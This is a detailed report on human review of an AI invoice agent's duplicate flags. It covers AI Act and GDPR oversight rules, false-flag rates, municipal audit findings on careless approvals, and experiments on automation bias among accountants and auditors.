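The human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act almost certainly doesn't apply to ordinary invoice checking. It covers only high-risk systems, which are mainly AI in certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

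Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Checking a company's supplier invoices isn't on the list. The entry on assessing individuals' creditworthiness makes an exception for "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

Those words limit only the credit-scoring entry and don't exempt fraud detection in general. Invoice checking falls outside the high-risk rules because no entry includes it. However, the employment entry covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. A company that extends its system to score reviewers, or to rank employees by how suspicious their approvals look, could therefore have a high-risk system even though the invoice agent isn't one.

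The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments moved the start date of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 14 will then require that people can oversee the system and intervene, but it generally won't require a person to approve each output.

### When the supplier is a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights over automated decisions to individuals, including sole traders and employees whose expense claims go through accounts payable. Acme Seals has no such rights because it is a company.

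Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Holding a freelance designer's invoice for a day while someone checks it probably doesn't have such an effect. Automatically refusing to pay the designer a month's income, or barring them from future work as a suspected fraudster, might well. The line is uncertain, partly because refusing to pay a bill doesn't cancel the debt.

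Exceptions apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the designer can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is looser, and permits most automated decisions of this kind with similar safeguards.

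A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "Refuse" whenever the agent recommends it. European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that a person with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned loans, but by analogy, a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow could count as the decision about the designer's invoice.

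Under US financial controls, an auditor therefore worries mostly about a reviewer who approves a bad invoice without looking, while the GDPR is more likely to matter when a reviewer rejects a good one.

### Where the company can choose

| Situation | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| US-listed company paying an ordinary invoice | An effective control, which can be a person, software or both |
| Private company paying a corporate supplier | Generally no particular form of approval, so the company chooses |
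| EU company refusing a sole trader's bill, with serious effects | A meaningful human decision, unless an exception applies |
| US federal agency making a payment | Certification by an authorised official |

Public bodies often have their own rules, as the last row shows. A US federal certifying official, unlike an AI agent, can be personally liable for an improper payment.

Listed companies have considerable freedom in designing the control, but the auditor will test it as they describe it. If the written procedure requires a person to compare both invoices for every flag, each unread flag is a deviation. A company that wants software to reject exact repeats and people to examine only near matches should write the procedure that way, and test the automatic rejections separately.

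## How many flags are false, and how much work do they make?

In most accounts payable offices, most duplicate flags are probably false because so few invoices are duplicates. Richmond's auditors searched one financial year's paid invoices for duplicates and checked every invoice the search flagged. About 1.5% of the flagged invoices were duplicates. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for an invoice agent that flags bills before payment, so any estimate for agents has to be partly calculated.

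### Why rare duplicates produce many false flags

The false-positive rate is the share of valid invoices that the software wrongly flags. It's easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be far higher. If *d* is the share of invoices that are duplicates, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*d* × *r*) / (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *f*)

The top line is the share of all invoices that are duplicates and are flagged. The bottom line adds the share that are valid but are flagged anyway.

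Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a year and 500 are duplicates. Software with 90% recall flags 450 of the duplicates, and the other 50 never reach the reviewer. If the software's false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 995 of the 99,500 valid invoices. The reviewer therefore gets 1,445 flags, of which 31% are correct.

At four minutes a flag, this takes about 96 hours a year, or a little under two hours a week. That's roughly 13 minutes for each real duplicate, which seems like little time to spend.

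But assuming 500 duplicates in 100,000 invoices may be too high. The Kansas City Auditor's *Continuous Auditing* (2021) found that duplicates made up 0.04% of the $2.5 billion that the Missouri city paid suppliers over 18 months. In Richmond's latest review, confirmed duplicates were about 0.02% of invoices. At Richmond's rate, the same software would catch 18 duplicates in 100,000 invoices and raise about 1,000 false flags, for a precision of under 2%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04% to bring precision back to 31%.

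A vendor's accuracy figure is not much help, because software that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5% of the invoices in the first example. Verschuuren and colleagues, who tested their models with about 100 valid pairs for every duplicate, warn that most flags can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. A precision figure from another customer may not apply either, since that customer may have more duplicates.

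### Moving the threshold

Software that gives each invoice a score flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more duplicates but also makes more work. Here are three invented settings for the same 100,000 invoices:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision | Duplicates missed | Hours at 4 minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 549 | 64% | 150 | 37 |
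| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,445 | 31% | 50 | 96 |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 5,465 | 9% | 10 | 364 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 100 more duplicates and adds about 60 hours of work, or 36 minutes per extra duplicate. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 40 more and adds another 268 hours, or 6.7 hours per extra duplicate.

Even 6.7 hours may be worth it for the duplicates newly discovered in Richmond's latest review, which averaged about $5,600, much more than a clerk earns in a day, but it clearly isn't for a $200 duplicate. The calculation also leaves out possible payment delays for the suppliers of 4,975 valid invoices, and it assumes that the reviewer checks the last flag as carefully as the first, which is doubtful when nine flags in ten are false.

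*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) reports figures for a related task, finding duplicate documents in a search tool for investigative reporters. At the threshold the team used, precision was 28% and recall was 86%. The team had adjusted the threshold by hand in response to reporters' feedback, and chose to favour recall. The recall estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%). A company would have similar trouble measuring its own recall, because it would need to search its unflagged invoices for a very small number of duplicates.

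#### Limits on dates and amounts

Some thresholds limit which invoices the software compares. The US Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the military's bills, has used both kinds of limit described here. *Case in Point* reports that its detection tools stopped about $120 million in duplicate payments in the 2005 financial year but missed more than $10 million. Recall was therefore at most about 92% by value, and lower if some duplicates were never found. Sorting out the false flags took "substantial labor", so the agency planned a new tool to reduce it.

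The new tool ignored possible duplicates of $250 or less and pairs that entered the system more than 25 days apart. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DFAS Controls over Duplicate Payments in One Pay Were Generally Effective* (2012) reports 11 duplicates, worth $162,547, in a sample of 331 payments that resembled others. The tool had missed nine of them, including four that were more than 25 days apart and one for exactly $250. It had also missed duplicates because their contract numbers differed, until the agency changed its rules in October 2010.

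The auditors used their own matching criteria and deliberately sampled more of the large payments, so the 11 out of 331 doesn't measure precision. Still, the misses show that such limits can let duplicate payments through. The agency agreed to test looser limits. It said it looks for the settings that give the most true flags with the fewest false ones, to make the best use of staff.

In *Advana improper payment tool will save millions*, Hardman (2021) credits the tool with helping to prevent 68,992 improper payments of all kinds, worth $16.8 billion, over ten years. The article comes from the agency itself and doesn't give the number of flags staff had to check, so we can't calculate precision from it either.

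### Richmond's reviews

Richmond's May 2026 review is the most detailed public count from accounts payable. The auditors searched two financial years of payments for two patterns:

- invoices above $500 with the same supplier, date and amount but different numbers
- invoices with the same number and amount that one department had paid to different suppliers

| Stage | Invoices | Value |
|---|---|---|
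| All invoices | 237,261 | About $5.4 billion |
| Matched one of the patterns | 5,249 | $45.2 million |
| Sent to departments for follow-up | 204 | $12.5 million |
| Confirmed as duplicates | 50 | $5.76 million |
| Undecided | 17 | $12,897 |

The confirmed total includes the $5.09 million wire transfer. The city had already recovered the money for 23 of the 50 duplicates, but nobody had previously identified or corrected the other 27.

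The auditors followed up only 204 of the 5,249 flagged invoices with departments, and found 50 duplicates. Some of the other 5,045 could also be duplicates, so the share of correct flags could be higher than 1% (50 of 5,249). The Richmonder's *City review finds almost $5.8 million in duplicate payments* could lead readers to take 1% as the actual share, because it mentions the 5,249 invoices and the 50 duplicates but not the 204.

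Of the 204 invoices the auditors chose, 50 were duplicates. That is 25%, or 33% if all the undecided invoices were duplicates too, and it is probably too high. Ali doesn't explain how the auditors chose the 204, but those invoices averaged about $61,000, or about $36,500 without the large wire transfer, compared with about $6,500 for the rest. If the auditors picked the invoices that looked most worth chasing, the rest would contain a smaller share of duplicates. The real precision is probably between 1% and 25%.

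The invoice count includes 107,026 one-time property tax rebates, which make duplicates look rarer than they are in ordinary purchasing. Without the rebates, the 50 duplicates would be about 0.04% of invoices rather than 0.02%.

#### Earlier years

Older reviews from the same office are better evidence on precision. Richmond City Auditor's *Citywide* (2024) reports a review of all 1,990 invoices that the auditors' search had found for the 2023 financial year, of which 30 (1.5%) were duplicates. Richmond City Auditor's *Citywide* (2023) counted 19 duplicates among 1,368 invoices (1.4%), and Richmond City Auditor (2022) counted 20 among 738 (2.7%).

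These lists may include both invoices from each suspicious pair. If so, the share of pairs that contained a real duplicate would be about twice as high, at roughly 3% to 5%. That would still leave about 19 or more false alarms for every real duplicate in most years.

The city processed about 146,873 invoices in the 2023 financial year, so the search wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the valid ones. That is close to the 1% in the invented example, but precision was about a twentieth as high, almost entirely because duplicates were much rarer.

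An invoice agent could do better than this. Richmond's ERP system already blocks a repeated invoice number from the same supplier, so the auditors were looking for duplicates it had missed. An agent that checks invoices on arrival would also see the easy duplicates, which should raise its precision. But if the ERP system catches those first, the agent's flags may look much more like the auditors' list.

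### What counts as a false flag?

The Toronto Auditor General's *Continuous Controls Monitoring Program* (2016) examined 20 high-risk pairs of invoices, selected from more than 500,000 invoices. The two invoices in each pair had the same number and amount. The city had made 11 of the 40 payments in error. Two were for duplicate invoices, and the other nine went to the wrong supplier. The number of false flags therefore depends on whether payments to the wrong supplier count as correct flags.

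Of the payments, 5% were for duplicate invoices and 28% were mistakes of some kind. If no pair contained more than one mistake, 11 of the 20 pairs, or 55%, were worth investigating. A reviewer who can only choose "duplicate" or "not a duplicate" would have to mark the nine misdirected payments as false flags, even though they were real errors. A company should add at least one more label, such as "other error", before it judges the software's precision.

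At the other extreme, a whole batch of flags can be false. Strathclyde Partnership for Transport (SPT), a Scottish public body, received 609 matches in early February 2025 from the data-matching exercise that Audit Scotland runs. According to SPT's *NFI outcomes* (2025), staff found no fraud or error in any of them. The matching had picked up SPT's many regular payments to suppliers. At four minutes each, 609 matches would take about 41 hours to check. However, Audit Scotland says that bodies that find no errors can often take this as assurance that their controls work.

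### How long does a flag take?

The four-minute figure is an assumption, and there are few measurements to check it against. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) reports that reviewers spent about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process the same invoices entirely by hand. The system had handled 955 real documents by January 2026. Gosmar heads AI at Tesisquare, whose engineers helped build the system, so this evidence comes partly from a vendor.

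The system flagged a document if it failed a check, for example because the subtotal and tax didn't add up to the total, or if the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, typically between 80% and 90%. Reviewers saw the document beside the fields the AI had extracted and corrected any errors, but they did not judge whether it was fraudulent.

Investigating a suspected duplicate usually takes longer than 45 seconds, especially if the reviewer has to phone the supplier. In the invented example, reviewing 1,445 flags would take 18 hours at 45 seconds each. At ten minutes each, roughly the time Ortiz spent on the Acme bill, it would take about 240 hours.

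*Better Bill GPT* (2025) also timed people, but they were checking whether legal invoices complied with billing rules. Compared with correcting a bill's fields, that is closer to judging the bill, but it isn't the same as deciding whether a flag is right.

Some cases don't fit into an average. Richmond's auditors asked departments for explanations and documents but still couldn't decide about 17 invoices, worth about $760 each on average. A reviewer with a payment run to finish might reasonably give up on an invoice of that size much sooner.

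#### From seconds to staff

Review time is also a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs. Gosmar and Zenezini project that a business with 100,000 invoices a year would need five full-time employees to review the 15% that are sent to them. But reviewing 15,000 documents at 45 seconds each takes only about 190 hours, while five people working 220 eight-hour days have 8,800 hours.

According to the paper, its staffing figures include overhead beyond handling the documents. But reviewing would take up only about 2% of the team's time, so either the overhead is very large or the projection is too cautious. A company planning its own staffing would do better to time how long real flags take to resolve over a few weeks, including phone calls and the wait for answers.

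The paper's headline figure of 97% automation is the share of documents that stayed within the AI system instead of going to older software or a manual portal, not the share that needed no human review.

### When there are more flags than time

The Welsh part of the British data-matching exercise produced 187,228 matches involving payments to suppliers, spread over 48 public bodies, according to Audit Wales' *National Fraud Initiative 2024-25*. Months later, at the end of July 2025, those bodies had closed 19,791 matches, or about 11%, and 16 of the bodies hadn't closed any. If each match took four minutes to review, the full list would take about 12,500 hours, or an average of 260 hours per body.

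Leaving matches unread can be sensible if most are false, but real duplicates can then go undetected. In Scotland, 37 of the duplicate payments reported in the latest exercise, worth £0.2 million, came from matches left over from the previous one. Audit Scotland attributes weaknesses in follow-up partly to the complexity of the work and partly to a shortage of staff.

One way to reduce the work is to have someone remove the obvious false flags first. Cheltenham Borough Council's *Summary of Audit Findings* (2025) reports that internal auditors searched 176,692 lines of payment data from several English councils and other organisations. They checked the possible duplicates for innocent explanations, such as a credit note, and sent only 73, worth £37,341, to the accounts payable team. Nine were still unresolved when the auditors wrote their summary.

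This gave the accounts payable team a short list, but auditors still had to do the first round of checking. If the auditors wrongly dismissed a real duplicate, the team would never have seen it.

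## Do accounts-payable staff check what they approve?

Accounts-payable staff do not always check what they approve. In several US cities, auditors have found payment errors that an approver could have caught by comparing the entry in the system with the attached invoice. It is hard to work out how often approvers skip that comparison, because auditors mostly see the errors that got through, not the ones that approvers corrected.

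These audits cover payment offices with ordinary accounting software, which gives the approver a simple duplicate warning or none, so none of them measures how people treat an AI agent's duplicate flags.

### Approvals in the same second

Deschutes County's *County accounting system (MUNIS) purchasing topics Part IV* (2021) comes closest to measuring staff attention. The Oregon county's internal auditors found that 37% of invoices had the same approval time as another item, down to the second. They took this as a sign of bulk approval, which they warned may make oversight ineffective.

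Most of the 37% of approvals that shared a second with another probably came from people approving several invoices at once. A working year has about 7.2 million seconds, so if the county made 50,000 approvals spread evenly across the year, only about 0.7% would share a second with another by coincidence.

The recorded approval time shows when the approver clicked, and they may have read the bill earlier. Oracle's *Bulk Approving Vendor Bills With Standard Vendor Bill Approval* describes a typical bulk-approval feature, in which the approver filters a list of bills by supplier and date, selects some and processes them together to save time. Someone could read every bill in the morning and approve them all at noon.

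The other 63% didn't necessarily get more attention, and in this figure two bills from one supplier count the same as a batch of sixty. Who approved in bulk also matters, because a finance officer who does so after a department manager has read the invoices does less harm than a manager who does so without reading them.

The auditors found relatively few duplicate invoices. This is mildly reassuring, but nearly all invoices are valid whether or not anyone checks them.

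#### Why monitoring was unfinished in 2025

The auditors recommended training approvers and periodically checking how much they used bulk approval. According to Deschutes County's *Follow-up Report County Accounting System (MUNIS) purchasing topics* (2022), the finance department had sent instructions to the people who approve purchasing-card spending and was planning a reminder for everyone who approves invoices. It had also asked for the auditors' search method so it could run the search every quarter. It aimed to do both tasks by December 2022 but said it needed a procurement specialist to deal with the recommendations properly.

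A year later, the department had completed six of the audit's ten recommendations. Departments across the county had taken an average of nine months to resolve a recommendation, while the unresolved ones were 26 months old on average. Deschutes County's *2023 Global Follow-up Report* (2023) concluded that departments were resolving the easy ones quickly while a backlog built up.

In 2024, staff were working on a new search for bulk approvals and expected to finish in summer 2025. Staff turnover then prevented them from building the automatic report, according to Deschutes County's *2025 Global Follow-up and Annual Report* (2025). By December 2025, this recommendation was the only one of the ten still open.

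The county does check every month that nobody has approved their own transaction. This is probably easier to keep up than a check for invoice batches too large to have been read, because self-approval breaks a clear rule, while deciding that a batch was too large takes judgment.

Without a later count, there is no way to tell whether the training reduced the 37%. The follow-ups also rely largely on what departments told the auditors, who didn't repeat the original tests.

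### Errors in plain view

The Kansas City Auditor's *General Services’ Payment Process Should Better Protect Public Resources* (2017) provides more direct evidence of missed checks. The Missouri city requires approvers to compare the invoice number on the supplier's bill with the one in PeopleSoft, its finance software. PeopleSoft doesn't accept the same number twice for one supplier.

Between May 2013 and October 2016, the General Services Department made at least 19 duplicate payments totaling over $24,000. Most happened because someone entered the invoice number incorrectly and the approver didn't catch it.

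The department also paid about $53,000 to nine wrong suppliers, a larger problem than the duplicates. The auditors said that approvers should have noticed these errors from the attached invoices. Over about two and a half years, the department also paid more than $15,000 in taxes on gas bills for one location, although the city is exempt and its rules require approvers to look for taxes.

The department didn't start using the three-way match until May 2016, so approval was the main check for most of this period. Matching might not have stopped the duplicates anyway, since eight in ten of the invoices paid twice in Trustmi's review had gone through the standard purchase-order process.

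#### Does a low duplicate rate mean that approvers are careful?

The department processed roughly 40,000 invoices in those three and a half years, so 19 duplicates is about one in 2,100. This low rate doesn't show that staff checked invoices carefully, because a careless office could have done about as well.

Suppose suppliers send second copies of 200 of the 40,000 invoices, or 0.5%. The software blocks any copy with the same invoice number as the original. If clerks mistype one of the two numbers in a tenth of these pairs, the software misses 20 copies. If approvers never looked at invoice numbers, the office would then pay those 20 invoices twice.

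These rates are invented, and the auditors' 19 is a minimum because they examined documents for only a selection of payments. But the example shows why a low rate is weak evidence that approvers check carefully. A mistyped number causes a duplicate payment only if a second copy arrives, so approvers can miss hundreds of typing errors without any loss to the city. To measure how well they check, someone would need to count the errors they corrected as well as the ones they missed.

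### Warnings that confuse people

The Kansas City auditors later examined duplicate payments across the whole city. Their audit plan, *Citywide Duplicate Payments* (2020), lists staff overriding system controls as one possible cause, along with typing errors, ignored procedures and fraud.

In a 2021 audit, the Kansas City Auditor put duplicates at only 0.04% of $2.5 billion in payments, but found that some of the people who entered or approved invoices had no training. The audit also found that the duplicate warning was unclear and gave confusing instructions. The auditors recommended a simpler message telling users that the invoice was already in the system and that they should not change the supplier's invoice number.

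Altering the invoice number is tempting because the software rejects an exact repeat. A clerk who thinks the second Acme bill is new, or who wants to clear the error message, can enter 1042A. The approver then sees a normal-looking entry and can detect the change only by comparing the entry with the number printed on the bill, a step that approvers in General Services had missed.

The recommendation suggests that some staff did change invoice numbers, but it doesn't establish how often.

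By contrast, the State of Idaho's *Possible Duplicate Invoice Message* tells users that the message "is not an error" and that they can reuse the invoice number if they need to. Users can click on the message to see the earlier invoice. Allowing reuse makes it easier to enter a real duplicate, but it also removes the reason to invent a new number, so a later search for repeated numbers could still find the pair.

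The University of Toronto's software gives a warning when the supplier, date and invoice number all match an earlier entry. The university's *How can I avoid processing a duplicate payment?* tells staff to enter the number exactly as it appears on the invoice. This depends on clerks following the advice, and neither Idaho nor Toronto provides figures on whether they do.

Some duplicate warnings don't give the approver a choice. In a post on Oracle's support forum, *Payment Request Duplicate Check* (2023), a PeopleSoft customer described a payment request that went to accounts payable and then to a supervisor. Accounts payable never received the duplicate warning. The supervisor did, but could only click "OK", which completed the approval. The customer expected to deal with the duplicates at a later step.

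This is one customer's account of one setup. But an auditor reading such a system's log might conclude that the supervisor had considered the warning and decided to pay, even though the warning's only button meant "approve".

### Missing documents and missing checks

Other audits found approved payments whose paperwork was incomplete or broke the rules. In Richmond, staff could pay some invoices through a special form that requires an approved reason for using it. Richmond City Auditor's *Department of Finance* (2020) reviewed 55 of these payments. In 15 cases, the form gave a reason that the policy didn't allow or had no approved reason at all, which an approver could have spotted without opening the invoice.

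*Verifying Vouchers*, the Syracuse City Auditor's summary of an audit in New York State, reports missing documents and a lack of independent checks during review. The city had paid $377,000 in utility charges for meters that could not be identified, and had kept paying for phone lines after they were disconnected. The auditor recommended that the city let the auditor's own office approve payments independently. This gives the office some interest in finding existing reviews weak, but that interest does not easily explain the unidentified meters.

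Approvers may check less carefully when payments are already behind, because questioning an invoice delays it further. Syracuse paid 40% of its bills late, and Kansas City's General Services Department paid only 59% within 30 days in the 2017 financial year, against a target of 95%.

An approver can carefully check an invoice's total, dates and supplier and still approve the wrong amount. Kansas City's health insurer charged the city a monthly fee for each enrolled employee. According to the Kansas City Auditor's *City Paid Health Benefits of Ineligible Former Employees* (2023), 376 of the 1,344 employees who left between April 2021 and April 2023 still appeared on the insurer's invoices afterwards. To notice, the approver would have had to compare the invoice with a current staff list.

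Sometimes the approver is looking at a document written by their own organization instead of the supplier's. The Jacksonville Council Auditor's Office found that city departments were writing "cover letters" to act as invoices, because the finance system could process these more easily. Comparing an entry with its cover letter won't reveal a mistake the department made when it wrote the letter.

Records can also show whether a second person did the checking. Deschutes County's *Clerk's Office Integrated Audit* (2025) estimated that the same employee had both entered and checked a document 33% of the time, despite a rule that separated the two jobs. These were documents in the county clerk's office, not invoices, but a payment office could have the same problem if a colleague's absence leaves one person to do both jobs.

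### Who catches the duplicates?

Many offices find their own mistakes. Kansas City departments had recovered $791,294, or 81%, of the $976,284 in duplicate payments in a citywide audit. The auditors identified nearly $200,000 that departments hadn't noticed, so departments had apparently found the rest themselves. Jacksonville identified and corrected more than $3.8 million in duplicate payments, and Richmond had already recovered 16 of the 23 duplicates in a 2021 Richmond City Auditor report.

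In Olathe, Kansas, finance staff found and reversed duplicate payments even though their software had no report listing possible duplicates. The Olathe City Auditor also examined reductions to supplier bills over about two years and found reasonable supporting documents for all 52 reductions above $2,000 and for a sample of 35 smaller ones. These results are better evidence of routine care than a low duplicate rate, because the auditor looked at ordinary transactions as well as failures.

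However, the recoveries all came after someone had approved the payment. An employee may have noticed the duplicate while reconciling the accounts, or the supplier may have pointed it out. A high recovery rate is therefore evidence that later checks work, and approvers missed every duplicate in the count.

#### The National Fraud Initiative

The Scottish and Welsh figures on supplier payments come from the National Fraud Initiative, a British data-matching exercise that sends each public body a list of possible duplicates among the payments that body has already made. Staff who open the list know that something may be wrong, so their task resembles reviewing flagged invoices more than ordinary approval does.

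Between April 2022 and March 2024, English bodies reported 819 duplicate payments worth about £11 million, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022* (2025). They also corrected or deleted 548 duplicate supplier records. So at least some staff investigate the matches and fix a cause of duplicate payments as well as the payments themselves.

The report puts recoveries at £10.3 million, or 93%. It describes this money as recovered in one place and as "in recovery" in another, so the figure could include money that bodies were still trying to get back. Luton Borough Council paid £34,000 twice after confusing suppliers with similar names, and got the money back only after threatening legal action.

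It's difficult to judge how much the English bodies missed. The report applies an estimated duplicate-payment rate of 1.5% to outgoing cash. The resulting figure of more than £3 billion for councils and the National Health Service (NHS) seems far too high, partly because the council portion is based on total service spending, not all of which passes through accounts payable.

Kansas City is a more useful comparison. The duplicates that its departments hadn't noticed came to about 0.008% of payments. At that rate, the same council and NHS spending would contain about £17 million of unnoticed duplicates a year. English bodies reported roughly £5.5 million a year. The gap could mean that staff missed real duplicates among their matches, or just that an American city is a poor guide to English councils.

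Public bodies in Wales had closed only about 11% of their supplier-payment matches. Staff may have opened others without closing them, but the backlog suggests that sending people a list of suspicious payments doesn't ensure that they will work through it.

### When an agent enters the invoice

Several of these problems could also occur with an invoice agent. In Kansas City, a clerk typed the invoice number and an approver was supposed to compare it with the bill. If an agent reads the number instead, the approver still has to make that comparison, and people who missed a clerk's errors would probably miss an agent's too. An agent may make fewer errors, but it also replaces a person who would have looked at the bill, so the approver may be the first human to see it.

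The bulk approvals in Deschutes County are weaker evidence about how approvers treat flagged invoices. Most of those invoices were presumably routine, and an approver who accepts twenty routine bills together might still investigate one that the software has marked as suspicious.

Agents' flags may also be wrong more often than the warnings in these offices. A repeated invoice number from the same supplier is a fairly strong sign of a duplicate, while an agent that looks for near matches could produce mostly false flags. Its reviewers would then have more reason than Kansas City's clerks had to expect a false alarm. But an agent can also explain its flag and show both invoices beside the delivery record, which might have prevented some of the confusion over the city's pop-up message.

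Someone still has to monitor the approvers when an agent replaces clerks. Deschutes County's auditors had a working way to find bulk approvals in 2021, and by 2022 the finance department had asked to use it. At the end of 2025, the county still had no automatic report. A company that intends to use its audit log to monitor reviewers should assign the job to someone and arrange for a replacement if that person leaves.

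## What do experiments show about people reviewing machine flags?

People who review a machine's output miss many problems. In three experiments, participants caught 14% of dangerous commands from a coding agent, about 41% of the errors in business documents, and about half of the fraudulent card payments in a review queue. No public experiment seems to have studied people reviewing duplicate invoices, so the evidence comes from related tasks, some much closer to accounts payable than others.

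### How a reviewer can go wrong

Suppose Acme sends a valid bill for a second delivery of seals and the agent flags it as a duplicate. If Ortiz accepts the flag, Acme doesn't get paid. When a bill is a duplicate, the company pays twice if Ortiz dismisses the flag, or if the agent doesn't flag it and Ortiz takes the missing flag as a sign that the bill is fine.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong flag or to assume an invoice is fine because the agent didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because it came from a machine, and it can lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag.

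A hurried reviewer may have neither attitude and just press the easiest button. The company then pays duplicates if that button is "Approve" and refuses valid bills if it is "Confirm duplicate". So we can't use an experiment in which people click through prompts to predict which mistake the same people would make on a different screen.

How much each type of mistake matters depends on the software. In the earlier example, a company has 100,000 invoices, including 500 duplicates, and its software flags 450 of the duplicates and 995 valid bills. If the reviewer dismisses a fifth of the correct flags and accepts 2% of the wrong ones, the company pays 90 duplicates that the software flagged and 50 that it didn't, and refuses about 20 valid bills.

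If the software flagged only 350 of the duplicates, the same reviewer would dismiss 70 correct flags, and another 150 duplicates would go through unflagged. Most of the loss would then come from the unflagged invoices.

### Accountants who use AI suggestions

The closest field evidence comes from bookkeeping. For *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie worked with a company that makes AI accounting software and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms. The software suggests an accounting category for each transaction and gives a confidence score, and the accountant can keep or change the suggestion.

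Experienced accountants were more selective about overriding the software. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, they tended to step in when its confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software had marked it as uncertain. But CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions.

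Accountants in general "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" when the AI suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction, Choi and Xie write in a passage quoted in MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

Following an uncertain suggestion is sometimes reasonable. If the software gives "repairs" a 60% chance and the accountant knows nothing else about the bill, "repairs" is the best guess. The habit does harm when the accountant could have found the right category by opening the bill.

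The firms in the study chose whether to use AI, and senior accountants may have had different clients from junior ones, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Choi and Xie have registered an experiment with about 300 accountants that could help separate these causes. They also surveyed 277 accountants, of whom 62% worried about errors in AI-generated reports. That sample isn't typical of the profession either, since nearly all the respondents used the partner company's software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

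The result may not carry over to invoices, mainly because a wrong category is easy to fix. An accountant can move the entry next month, whereas a duplicate payment takes money out of the company's bank account. People may check more carefully when money is about to go out, though the payment errors that approvers missed in Kansas City suggest they don't always.

### Auditors who follow up red flags

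An auditor's software may flag something suspicious, and the auditor then decides whether to pursue it. Ortiz does something similar with flagged invoices.

Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, gave practising auditors red flags from a data-analysis tool and varied the tool's false-positive rate. When the rate was higher, the auditors showed less scepticism towards the red flags. In auditing, scepticism means questioning the evidence and assessing it critically, so a less sceptical auditor is more likely to dismiss a red flag.

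Li, in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey*, attributes this to the burden of investigating false alarms, each of which takes time, can delay the audit report and can strain relations with the client. Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, told NC State (2021) that firms sometimes punish auditors for reasonable investigations that cost money and find nothing. A reviewer in accounts payable could face similar pressure. If Ortiz holds ten valid bills in a row, ten suppliers may complain, and the purchasing manager will hear about it.

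This response is partly sensible. In most of Richmond's reviews, fewer than 3% of the invoices on the auditors' list were duplicates, and a reviewer with a list like that should spend less time on each flag than one whose flags are usually right. But the response becomes a failure when the reviewer stops looking for the few real duplicates.

The effect may be weaker for invoices, because investigating a flag takes less work. An auditor may have to question a client's managers about a red flag, while Ortiz can often resolve a flagged invoice by opening two bills and a goods receipt.

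#### Flags from somebody else's test

Auditors also seem less likely to act on a flag from a test they didn't build. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment with 173 audit practitioners. Each read a scenario in which a data test showed that a company's sales figures made sense except for one section that might indicate fraud. In one version the participant had developed the test, and in another they had inherited it from someone else.

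Of the participants who had developed the test, 54% said the figures needed more work and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Of those who had inherited it, 26% said more work was needed. The researchers attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test was theirs. Among participants who also received a memo on how the test was developed, 34% followed up.

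Most invoice reviewers are like the participants who inherited the test, since a vendor or the IT department usually chooses the agent and its rules. But the participants responded to one written scenario, with no real client and no queue. The red flag was also vaguer than a duplicate flag, which gives the reviewer two specific bills to compare.

#### When the evidence comes from AI

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested algorithm aversion by giving auditors evidence that contradicted management's figure for a complex estimate. Some auditors received the evidence from their firm's AI system and others from a human specialist. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller changes to management's figure.

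In accounts payable, a comparable case would be a supplier insisting that both its bills are valid when the agent reports that only one delivery arrived. Ortiz might give in to the supplier sooner than if a warehouse colleague had reported the single delivery.

The auditors discounted the AI most when management had used relatively objective inputs. Aversion may therefore persist with invoices, even though Ortiz can check the delivery record, while a complex estimate has no right answer to look up. The result also dates from before most accountants had used a language model. In a later study by two of the same researchers, reliance depended partly on how the audit firm described the AI's ability to adapt, according to Gies College of Business (2025), so aversion is probably not a fixed trait of auditors.

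Choi and Xie's accountants tended to go along with the AI, while these auditors tended to resist it. Effort may partly explain the difference, since keeping a suggested category takes no work, but acting on the AI's evidence in an audit means arguing with the client. Effort can't fully explain it, though, because auditors who got their evidence from a human specialist were more willing to have the same argument.

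### Fraud analysts at an online shop

Fraud analysts who review card payments do nearly the same job as invoice reviewers. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took part in two experiments in which three professional analysts reviewed real transactions from a large online retailer.

The retailer's software gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It approves those below 500 and rejects those above 617. The analysts review the uncertain cases in between, plus a few that other rules pick out. They can see details such as the shipping address, the items and the card's history.

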